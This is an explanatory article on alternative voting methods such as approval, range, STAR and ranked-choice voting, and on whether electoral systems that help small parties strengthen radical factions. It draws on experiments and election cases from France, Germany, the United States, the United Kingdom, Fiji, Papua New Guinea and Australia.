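Candidates encouraged supporters to vote for only one person. During the 2022 race for mayor of Fargo, Tim Mahoney guessed that every candidate was telling supporters to "just vote once." Shannon Roers Jones, a challenger, planned to tell voters that voting only for their favorite was the best way to elect that person. This is how the Burr dilemma begins, but it had no visible effect on the outcome of that race, which Mahoney won by more than 30 points.

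A June 2020 poll by the Center for Election Science, which supports approval voting, was more favorable. Of 505 likely voters in Fargo, 69% said they could vote for their favorite without worrying about who was electable, including 81% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

### Experiments at French and German polling places

Researchers in France have tested approval and range voting during presidential elections, when voters have real candidates in mind. They set up tables at polling stations and invited people who had just voted to fill in an experimental ballot. Volunteers tend to be further left than other voters, so the researchers use the official results to adjust their estimates.

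Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten ran the first of these experiments in April 2002, in the town of Orsay and the village of Gy-les-Nonains. About 2,600 people took part, more than three-quarters of those who voted at the six polling stations. On average, they approved about three of the 16 candidates.

| 2002 first round | Official vote | Estimated national approval |
|---|---|---|
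| Jacques Chirac, center-right | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen, far right | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| Lionel Jospin, Socialist | 16.2% | 32.9% |

Le Pen reached the official runoff because left-wing voters split among many candidates, and Chirac then beat him with 82% of the vote. According to the approval voting estimates, Chirac would have faced Jospin instead.

During the 2007 French presidential election, Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim collected experimental ballots from about 2,800 people in three places. Participants voted by approval and also scored each candidate 0, 1 or 2. François Bayrou, a centrist who finished third in the official first round with 18.6%, came first. Baujard, Igersheim, Laslier and others repeated the experiment with 2,340 people in 2012. François Hollande, the Socialist who won the real election, still led, but Marine Le Pen dropped from third place to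 below Bayrou and the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon.

The researchers concluded that France's two-round system favors candidates who arouse strong feelings, while approval and range voting favor those acceptable to a broad set of voters. Their findings are the best evidence from real electorates that the two methods can help centrists and hurt polarizing candidates. Small parties also gained support. Eva Joly, the Green candidate in 2012, had 2% of the official vote but approval from about a quarter of voters. That much approval would not have won her the presidency, but it might have made her party harder to ignore.

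The 2012 experiment also compared several scoring scales. People treated −1 on a scale from −1 to 1 differently from 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, even though each is the lowest score on its scale, and this affected some candidates more than others. The choice of numbers on a range ballot can therefore influence the result.

In 2012, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Đura-Georg Granić reported two similar experiments in Germany. They asked voters to fill in approval ballots in the town of Messel during the 2008 state election in Hesse, and in Konstanz during the 2009 federal election. Smaller parties gained ground on the largest ones. Germany already elects its parliament by proportional representation, so small parties there are better established than in the United States, and voters have more reason to consider them.

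The experimental ballots didn't count, so participants had no reason to withhold approval from a second choice, and campaigns had no reason to tell them to. People approved around three candidates on average in the Orsay experiment and 1.4 in St. Louis's real election, partly because France had four times as many candidates, but perhaps also because voters are more cautious when their ballots count. The candidates had planned their campaigns for the official rules, so the experiments can't show how they would have adapted to different ones.

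### The 2016 presidential election

Igersheim, François Durand, Aaron Hamlin and Laslier surveyed more than 2,000 Americans shortly before the 2016 election. Participants voted under plurality, approval, range and ranked-choice rules. One group chose among the four main nominees, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. The other group had nine options, including Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz and Michael Bloomberg.

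With nine candidates, Clinton won under plurality and ranked-choice voting, while Sanders won under approval and range voting. Sanders was also the Condorcet winner. Johnson and Stein did much better on approval ballots than on plurality ballots but did not come close to winning.

Sanders was the furthest left of the well-known candidates, so a broadly acceptable candidate isn't always an ideological centrist. But his popularity was partly hypothetical, because he had lost the Democratic nomination months earlier and Republicans were no longer attacking him. Hamlin was then executive director of the Center for Election Science, which is a reason for some caution, although the survey's ranked-choice results match the center squeeze that other researchers have described.

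### Organizations that gave up approval voting

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted approval voting in 1987. Its leaders worried that their own nominees could split the vote and let a dissident who got on the ballot by petition win. The institute dropped the method in 2002, by which time the threat from petition candidates had faded. Brams and Fishburn later reported that the executive director explained the decision by saying that few members were using approval voting and that it no longer seemed necessary.

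Alumni of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire used approval voting to choose some of its trustees. Between 2004 and 2007, four critics of the administration won seats after getting on the ballot by petition. Each ran against several official nominees, whose supporters often failed to approve all of them. In 2009, alumni voted by 82% to 18% to abandon the method. Plurality voting would have divided the official nominees' supporters at least as much, and more than half the voters approved the last of the four critics to win. The vote shows that a dispute over winners can turn people against a voting method that didn't cause the result.

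Dartmouth students began electing their student body president by approval voting in 2011, but the winner usually had less than 40% support. In 2014 and 2016, more than 80% of voters approved just one candidate. Students returned to plurality voting before the 2017 election. Low-interest campus contests are a poor guide to congressional elections, but they show that voters may ignore the option to approve more than one candidate.

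### Range and STAR voting in public elections

No American city or state has elected public officials by range voting. The closest national example is Latvia, where people vote for one party and can then give each of its candidates a plus, cross the name out or leave it unmarked. These marks work like a three-point range ballot, but they only decide which of the party's candidates take its seats, so they don't affect competition between parties.

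STAR voting has a short record of use inside political parties. In 2020, the Independent Party of Oregon used it in its primary, and Oregon's Democrats used it to choose delegates to their national convention.

All attempts so far to bring STAR voting into public elections have failed. They took place in and around Eugene, Oregon, where the method has its strongest support. Lane County voters rejected it in 2018, with about 48% in favor. In 2020, Eugene's city council split 4 to 4 on whether to put it on the ballot. Supporters then gathered signatures for a city measure, which lost by about two to one in May 2024. In November 2024, voters in nearby Oakridge rejected a trial of the method.

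Approval voting lost badly to ranked-choice voting in Seattle in November 2022. The city asked voters whether to change the ballot for city primaries and, if so, which of the two methods to use. A bare majority wanted a change, and about three-quarters of those who answered the second question chose ranked-choice voting.

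## Whether more parties strengthen radical factions

A reform that helps small parties could also help parties far from the median voter. A lower barrier may let such a party win seats, and if no large party has a majority, it may demand concessions in return for its votes. Holding seats may also make its views more respectable, and larger parties may copy its policies to win back voters. Winning seats with a small, scattered vote generally requires proportional representation, but the other gains can occur in single-seat districts, where a radical faction can also gain power by taking over a large party.

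### Winning seats with a small vote

France's elections in the 1980s show how much the barrier to winning seats matters. In 1986, France elected its National Assembly by proportional representation, and the far-right National Front won 35 seats with about 10% of the vote. In 1988, after France had returned to single-seat districts with runoffs, the party won one seat with about the same share of the vote.

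The more seats a district has, the smaller the share of the vote a party needs to win one. The Netherlands fills 150 seats from one national count, so 0.67% of the vote is enough for a seat. Many countries keep out very small parties by setting a minimum share, often between 3% and 5%.

A lower barrier doesn't necessarily bring radical parties more votes. Carter's *Does PR promote political extremism?* (2004) compared extreme-right parties in Western Europe and found that their vote share appeared unrelated to the type of electoral system. Proportional representation mainly turns the votes these parties already have into seats.

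Ranked-choice, approval and range voting for single seats don't give a small radical party such easy entry, because it would need support from many voters of other parties. A radical candidate whose opponents are divided often does better under plurality voting, though in Barbaro's model approval voting sometimes elects a polarizing candidate who would lose under plurality.

### Holding the balance of power

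In Israel, which uses proportional representation, a small party can gain a lot when a government needs its votes. After the 2022 election, Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc held 64 of 120 seats, 14 of them won by a far-right alliance. One of the alliance's leaders, Itamar Ben-Gvir, who had been convicted of inciting racism, became minister of national security.

A radical faction inside a large party can bargain in the same way under plurality voting. In January 2023, about 20 Republicans in the U.S. House blocked Kevin McCarthy from becoming speaker until the fifteenth ballot. To win them over, McCarthy agreed that any one member could force a vote on removing the speaker. That October, eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove him.

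A radical faction gets its power from a narrow majority, or from the lack of one. A new voting method would make these conditions more likely if it brought several small parties into a closely divided legislature. It could also make them less likely if moderates from both sides could govern together without the radicals, as they have done in Alaska.

### What changes after a radical party enters parliament

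When a radical party wins seats, voters may change how they describe their own politics. In *Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?*, Bischof and Wagner studied the 2002 Dutch election, when the anti-immigration Pim Fortuyn List won its first seats. They compared where 1,404 people placed themselves on an 11-point left-right scale before and after the election. The average squared distance from the median rose by 0.121 from about 1.63, an increase of roughly 7%. On average, supporters of right-wing parties moved right and supporters of left-wing parties moved left.

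An assassin had killed the party's leader, Pim Fortuyn, shortly before the election. People interviewed between the murder and the election were no more polarized than people interviewed before the murder, so it probably does not explain the change. Bischof and Wagner say they can't rule out other events around the election.

They then looked for lasting effects in surveys of 1.7 million people in 17 European countries between 1973 and 2016. After a radical-right party first entered parliament, the spread of voters' positions on a ten-point scale grew by 0.09 to 0.13 points more than in countries without such a party. Bischof and Wagner describe this as about half a standard deviation, but that standard deviation measures how much the spread usually differs between countries and years. The spread averages about 2.1 points, so it grew by only 4% to 6%. Another method, which combined several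 real countries into an artificial one for comparison, gave a larger increase of 0.30 points, but it covered only four countries where a radical-right party had entered parliament.

The same tests found no effect when Green parties entered parliament. The increase therefore seems to come from the radical right rather than from having more parties. Bischof and Wagner suggest that radical-right parties broke a stronger taboo and did more to turn politics toward immigration and national identity than Green parties did.

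Some voters may have held radical views all along and become more willing to admit them. Valentim's *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* tested this with surveys taken after 58 elections in 21 countries. Such surveys usually find fewer radical-right voters than the official count, because some supporters won't tell an interviewer how they voted. When a radical-right party narrowly missed the share of the vote needed for seats, surveys found only about half its voters. When it narrowly entered parliament, the proportion was 37 to 51 percentage points higher. Center-right parties showed no clear jump, so the result doesn't come only from people wanting to say they backed a winner.

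This effect can also occur without proportional representation. The UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union and reduce immigration, won 12.7% of the vote and one seat in Britain's 2015 election. The proportion of its voters who admitted supporting it rose by about 20 percentage points relative to the trend for the three main parties. But UKIP's vote had also quadrupled since 2010, which could have made its supporters feel less isolated even without a seat.

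Neither study measures hostility between parties. Dalheimer's *When the Radical Right Enters Parliament* examines feelings toward parties in Germany after the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) entered the national parliament in 2017. AfD voters became more sympathetic to other parties. Other voters remained as cold toward the AfD as before, but often felt warmer toward one another for a short time. A radical party's entry can therefore spread voters further apart on the left-right scale without worsening affective polarization, at least in Germany.

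### When larger parties copy radical ones

Larger parties often take a harder line on immigration when the radical right succeeds, but public opinion might explain both changes. In *The Causal Effect of Radical Right Success on Mainstream Parties' Policy Positions*, Abou-Chadi and Krause (2018) separated the effect of radical-right success from that of public opinion by comparing elections in which a radical-right party narrowly won seats with elections in which it narrowly missed them. *Radical right success and mainstream parties' anti-immigrant policy shifts* (Abou-Chadi and Krause, 2018) gives the example of Greece, where a party needs 3% of the vote to enter parliament. Public opinion is much the same whether a radical party gets 2.9% or 3.1%, but the party wins seats only with 3.1%.

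Center-left and center-right parties both moved further against immigration when the radical party entered parliament. According to Kaftan and Bormann's *Polarization, Fragmentation, and Democratic Deconsolidation in Interwar Europe*, the shift equals the distance on cultural issues between the Dutch center-left Labour Party and the center-right People's Party for Freedom and Democracy in 2010. The radical-right Party for Freedom was more than three times that distance away, so a party that moved this far would still have been well short of the radical position.

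Mainstream parties don't seem to win voters back from the radical right by copying its stance on immigration. A policy brief from FES, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, reports on voters who switched parties in 13 countries between 1989 and 2017 and concludes that moving right on immigration did not help. *When everyone talks about migration*, by Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-García, examines 37 mainstream parties in 14 elections when immigration was among the public's main concerns, which is when copying should work best. Parties that did not move right generally avoided heavy losses to the radical right. The British Conservatives in 2015 were an exception, unless their hostility to the European Union counts as moving right.

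These comparisons can't fully show cause and effect, because the parties most afraid of losing voters may be the most likely to copy. Schwörer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Thesen reached a different conclusion. After accounting for news coverage of immigration and of the radical right, Thesen found that copying was associated with slower growth in the radical-right vote.

Under plurality voting, a radical party with no seats can lead a larger party to copy its positions, because it only has to threaten the larger party's votes. Ranked-choice voting weakens that threat, but the larger party still has a reason to copy because it has to earn second-choice votes from the radical party's supporters.

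### UKIP and Reform UK

UKIP, whose main goal was to take Britain out of the European Union, never won more than one seat in a general election. It had none in the House of Commons in January 2013, when David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, promised a referendum on leaving. He did so partly because UKIP's leader, Nigel Farage, was drawing voters away from the Conservatives, and partly because many Conservative members of Parliament also wanted a referendum. In 2016 Britain voted by 52% to 48% to leave.

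Britain is an imperfect example of radical influence under plurality voting, because it elected its members of the European Parliament by proportional representation. UKIP came first in the 2014 European election, and the seats it won gave it money, publicity and credibility with voters.

Farage's later party, Reform UK, led national polls for much of 2025 despite having few seats. Both traditional governing parties hardened their policies. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to withdraw from the European Convention on Human Rights, and in November the Labour government announced stricter asylum rules, partly modeled on Denmark's.

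Plurality voting keeps a radical party out only while the party is small or its support is thinly spread. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. A radical party could do the same if its opponents were as divided. Under proportional representation, a party with 34% of the vote would win about a third of the seats and would need partners to govern.

### Are parties more extreme under proportional representation?

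Comparisons between countries have produced conflicting results. Ezrow (2008), in *Parties' Policy Programmes and the Dog that Didn't Bark*, measured parties' average distance from the center of their party system in 15 countries and found no evidence that proportional systems promote extreme positions. Dow (2011) found that parties in 31 democracies were further apart where the rules were more proportional, while less proportional rules encouraged them to cluster near the center. The United States is an exception to this tendency, since it has plurality voting and two parties that are far apart.

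Kurella and Barbaro (2024), in *On the Polarization Premium for radical parties in PR electoral systems*, argue that the trouble with proportional representation is the ballot. A voter usually marks one party, so a party loses nothing by making itself hated by people who would never vote for it. Using surveys from 79 elections in 27 countries, they compared each party's share of first choices with its share of points under a Borda count, which gives more points for higher rankings. They defined polarizing parties as those with many supporters that more people ranked last than in the middle. These parties' share of first choices was about six percentage points higher than their Borda share.

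Some of that advantage may come from arithmetic. With four parties, a Borda count can't give any party more than half the points, even if every voter ranks it first. It therefore reduces the shares of popular parties, whether or not they are polarizing, and Kurella and Barbaro counted a party as polarizing only if more than 10% of voters supported it. Their comparison also doesn't show that plurality voting in single-seat districts would restrain polarizing parties, because plurality voting, too, counts only first choices.

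The evidence on hostility is more favorable to having several parties. Protect Democracy, which supports proportional representation, cites research that found less hostility between parties in countries with multiparty coalitions. Will Horne, James Adams and Noam Gidron found that voters in Western democracies felt warmer toward parties that had governed alongside their own, even after the coalition ended. Parties that already get along are more likely to form coalitions, which makes it harder to establish that governing together causes the warmth. A radical party that other parties refuse to govern with gains nothing from this effect.

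In Europe between the world wars, having parties with positions very far apart was associated with a decline in democracy, particularly where there were few parties. Kaftan and Bormann found this in 129 elections in 25 European democracies between 1919 and 1939. They reason that with only two camps, losing an election is more frightening, and an extreme party is more likely to govern alone. They were testing the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's argument that democracy was in most danger when a system had both many parties and extreme ones, and the period is usually cited as a warning against having many parties. Their data give each party one fixed position for the whole period, so the study doesn't capture parties becoming more radical over time.

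### Capturing one of two large parties

The main argument for allowing more parties is that radicals can gain more power in a two-party system. Protect Democracy points out that in a multiparty system, extremists who are unwelcome in the large parties tend to form their own and win a limited number of seats. In the United States, they have good reason to take over a large party instead, and if they succeed, its moderate voters have no alternative except the other major party.

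Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, half of whom favor one party, and 10,000 of those vote in its primary. In a crowded field, a radical candidate could win the nomination with 35% of the primary vote, or 3,500 votes. Party loyalty might then bring the nominee close to 50,000 votes in November. If the radicals instead formed their own party and attracted 35% of the old party's 50,000 supporters, they would have 17.5% of the vote and, under proportional representation, about the same share of the seats.

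Donald Trump's nomination in 2016 is the best-known possible example. Seventeen major candidates entered the Republican race. Trump took all 50 of South Carolina's delegates with 32.5% of the vote and finished the primaries with about 45% nationally. Many of his opponents concluded he won only because they had not united behind one rival.

In 2020, Jonathan Woon and co-authors disputed this. They concluded from survey data on Republican voters' preferences that Trump would have beaten his main rivals head-to-head. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard had earlier analyzed polls from March 2016, which suggested that at least one rival could have beaten him. The results depend on who was surveyed and when, because Trump's support grew as he won primaries and other candidates withdrew. By April he was winning outright majorities, including about 60% in New York.

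In a 2021 study of the general election, Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger used ratings of the candidates by voters from all parties and found that Trump would have lost two-person races against Hillary Clinton, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. Johnson and Stein may have done well partly because few people knew enough about them to dislike them. This study and the one by Woon and his co-authors could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because a candidate can be the favorite of most Republicans and lose to every opponent in the country as a whole.

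If so, ranked-choice or approval voting in the Republican primary would not have stopped Trump. Either method can help a divided party majority defeat a candidate it opposes, but neither can stop a candidate whom most of the party's primary voters want. A reform would have to let Trump's Republican rivals reach the general election, where other voters could support them.

Having more parties doesn't prevent a radical one from becoming the largest. The Party for Freedom came first in the 2023 Dutch election with about 24% of the vote. It joined the government only by forming a coalition with three other parties, which refused to accept its leader, Geert Wilders, as prime minister.

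### Ranked-choice voting in Fiji and Papua New Guinea

Fiji adopted ranked-choice voting in 1997 to reduce conflict between indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. The system's designers hoped that candidates would moderate their positions to win second choices from the other group. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman found that more votes passed from moderates to extremists than the reverse.

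In Fiji, a small radical party gained influence over the government under ranked-choice voting in single-seat districts. In the first election under this system, in 1999, the moderate National Federation Party won about a third of the Indo-Fijian vote but no seats. The rival Labour Party won every seat reserved for Indo-Fijians, and its leader became Fiji's first Indo-Fijian prime minister. Armed indigenous nationalists overthrew his government a year later. After the 2001 election, the largest indigenous party held 32 of 71 seats and governed with the Conservative Alliance, a radical party with six seats that included supporters of the coup. The government later proposed a law that could have granted amnesty to people involved in the coup.

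Other election rules also contributed. In 46 of the 71 districts, only members of one ethnic group could vote or run, so candidates there could not win votes from other groups. Voters could tick a party's box to let the party decide their lower rankings, and more than nine in ten did. Party leaders used those rankings for tactical deals, sometimes with parties whose views were far from those of their own supporters. Donald Horowitz, whose work influenced the reform, has defended ranked-choice voting against Fraenkel and Grofman's criticism.

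Papua New Guinea had a better experience with ranked-choice voting, which it used for three elections between 1964 and 1972, before independence from Australia. Benjamin Reilly found that candidates sought second choices in villages loyal to their rivals and sometimes campaigned together. After independence the country switched to plurality voting. Clans ran their own candidates, and by 2002 most winners had less than 20% of the vote. Armed violence forced officials to abandon the election in several districts that year.

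The country returned to ranking for its 2007 election and required voters to rank three candidates. Winners had wider support and the election was more peaceful, though the government had also sent more police and soldiers. The improvement did not last everywhere, since violence killed dozens of people around the 2022 election.

The difference between the two countries fits the theory of second choices. Most districts in Papua New Guinea contain many clans, none with a majority, so a candidate needs support from other clans. In most Fijian districts, a candidate could win with the votes of one group. American districts where one party dominates are closer to Fiji in this respect. The comparison is limited because clan rivalry in Papua New Guinea has little to do with ideology.

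### One Nation in Australia

Australia has used ranked-choice voting in races involving an established radical-right party, One Nation, which Pauline Hanson founded in 1997 to oppose Asian immigration and special programs for Aboriginal people. The party's results differed greatly between two elections in 1998.

In Queensland's state election that June, the conservative parties advised their supporters to rank One Nation above Labor. One Nation received 23% of first choices and won 11 of 89 seats, some of them with the help of conservative voters who had ranked it below their own party. In October's national election, the large parties advised their supporters to rank it last almost everywhere. One Nation received 8% nationally and won no seats in the House of Representatives.

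Hanson ran in the Queensland district of Blair and led with 36% of first choices, against 25% for Labor and 22% for the Liberal candidate. She would have won under plurality voting if first choices had been the same. But supporters of eliminated candidates mostly ranked her below the Liberal, who won 53% to 47%.

Keeping One Nation out of the House did not stop larger parties from copying it. In 1998 One Nation proposed giving refugees only temporary protection. The conservative government criticized the idea but introduced temporary protection visas the next year, as more asylum seekers were arriving by boat.

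The large parties have since diverged in their attitudes to One Nation. In 2025 the Coalition recommended One Nation as the second choice in most districts, and One Nation cooperated in return. Of the ballots that ranked One Nation first, about half placed the Coalition above Labor in 2016, compared with 64% in 2022 and 74% in 2025. One Nation still won no House seats in 2025, with 6.4% of first choices, because its candidates rarely lasted to the final round. In the Senate, which uses proportional representation, it won three of the 40 available seats with a slightly smaller share.

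One Nation gained a House seat without an election in December 2025, when Barnaby Joyce, a former deputy prime minister, joined the party. By early 2026 it led the Coalition in some national polls. If that support lasts until an election, One Nation will finish above the Coalition in more seats, and Coalition voters' lower rankings will decide whether it wins them.

### When other parties shut radicals out

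A majority requirement protects against a radical candidate only if enough voters prefer the alternative. Suppose 27 of 100 voters support a radical-right candidate, 25 a conservative and 48 a center-left candidate. Under ranked-choice voting, officials eliminate the conservative. The radical then wins 51 to 49 if 24 of the conservative's 25 supporters rank the radical second. If only 15 do, the center-left candidate wins 58 to 42.

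Approval voting could elect the conservative in the same race. The conservative needs approval from 24 of the other 75 voters to pass the center-left candidate's 48 approvals. Those voters could be radicals who want to stop the left or center-left voters who want to stop the radical. But if the conservative's supporters approve the radical and the radical's supporters approve nobody else, the radical wins with 52. Range voting would give the same results if everyone used only the top and bottom scores.

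French parties showed in 2024 that they can effectively exclude a radical party in single-seat districts. The National Rally, formerly the National Front, and its allies led the first round of the parliamentary election with 33% of the vote. More than 200 candidates from the left and center then withdrew from the runoffs to avoid splitting the vote against the National Rally's alliance, which finished third in seats. Under plurality voting, the alliance would have won many of the districts where it led the first round.

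Under proportional representation, other parties can exclude a radical party after the election by refusing to govern with it. The AfD doubled its vote share to 20.8% in Germany's 2025 election, but every other party refused to govern with it, and the center-right and center-left formed a coalition. That kept the AfD out of power but made it the largest opposition party, able to blame both governing parties for whatever went wrong. American parties would find this harder to do. Republican leaders who wanted to isolate a radical faction would have to govern with Democrats, and in most states their own primary voters could punish them for it.
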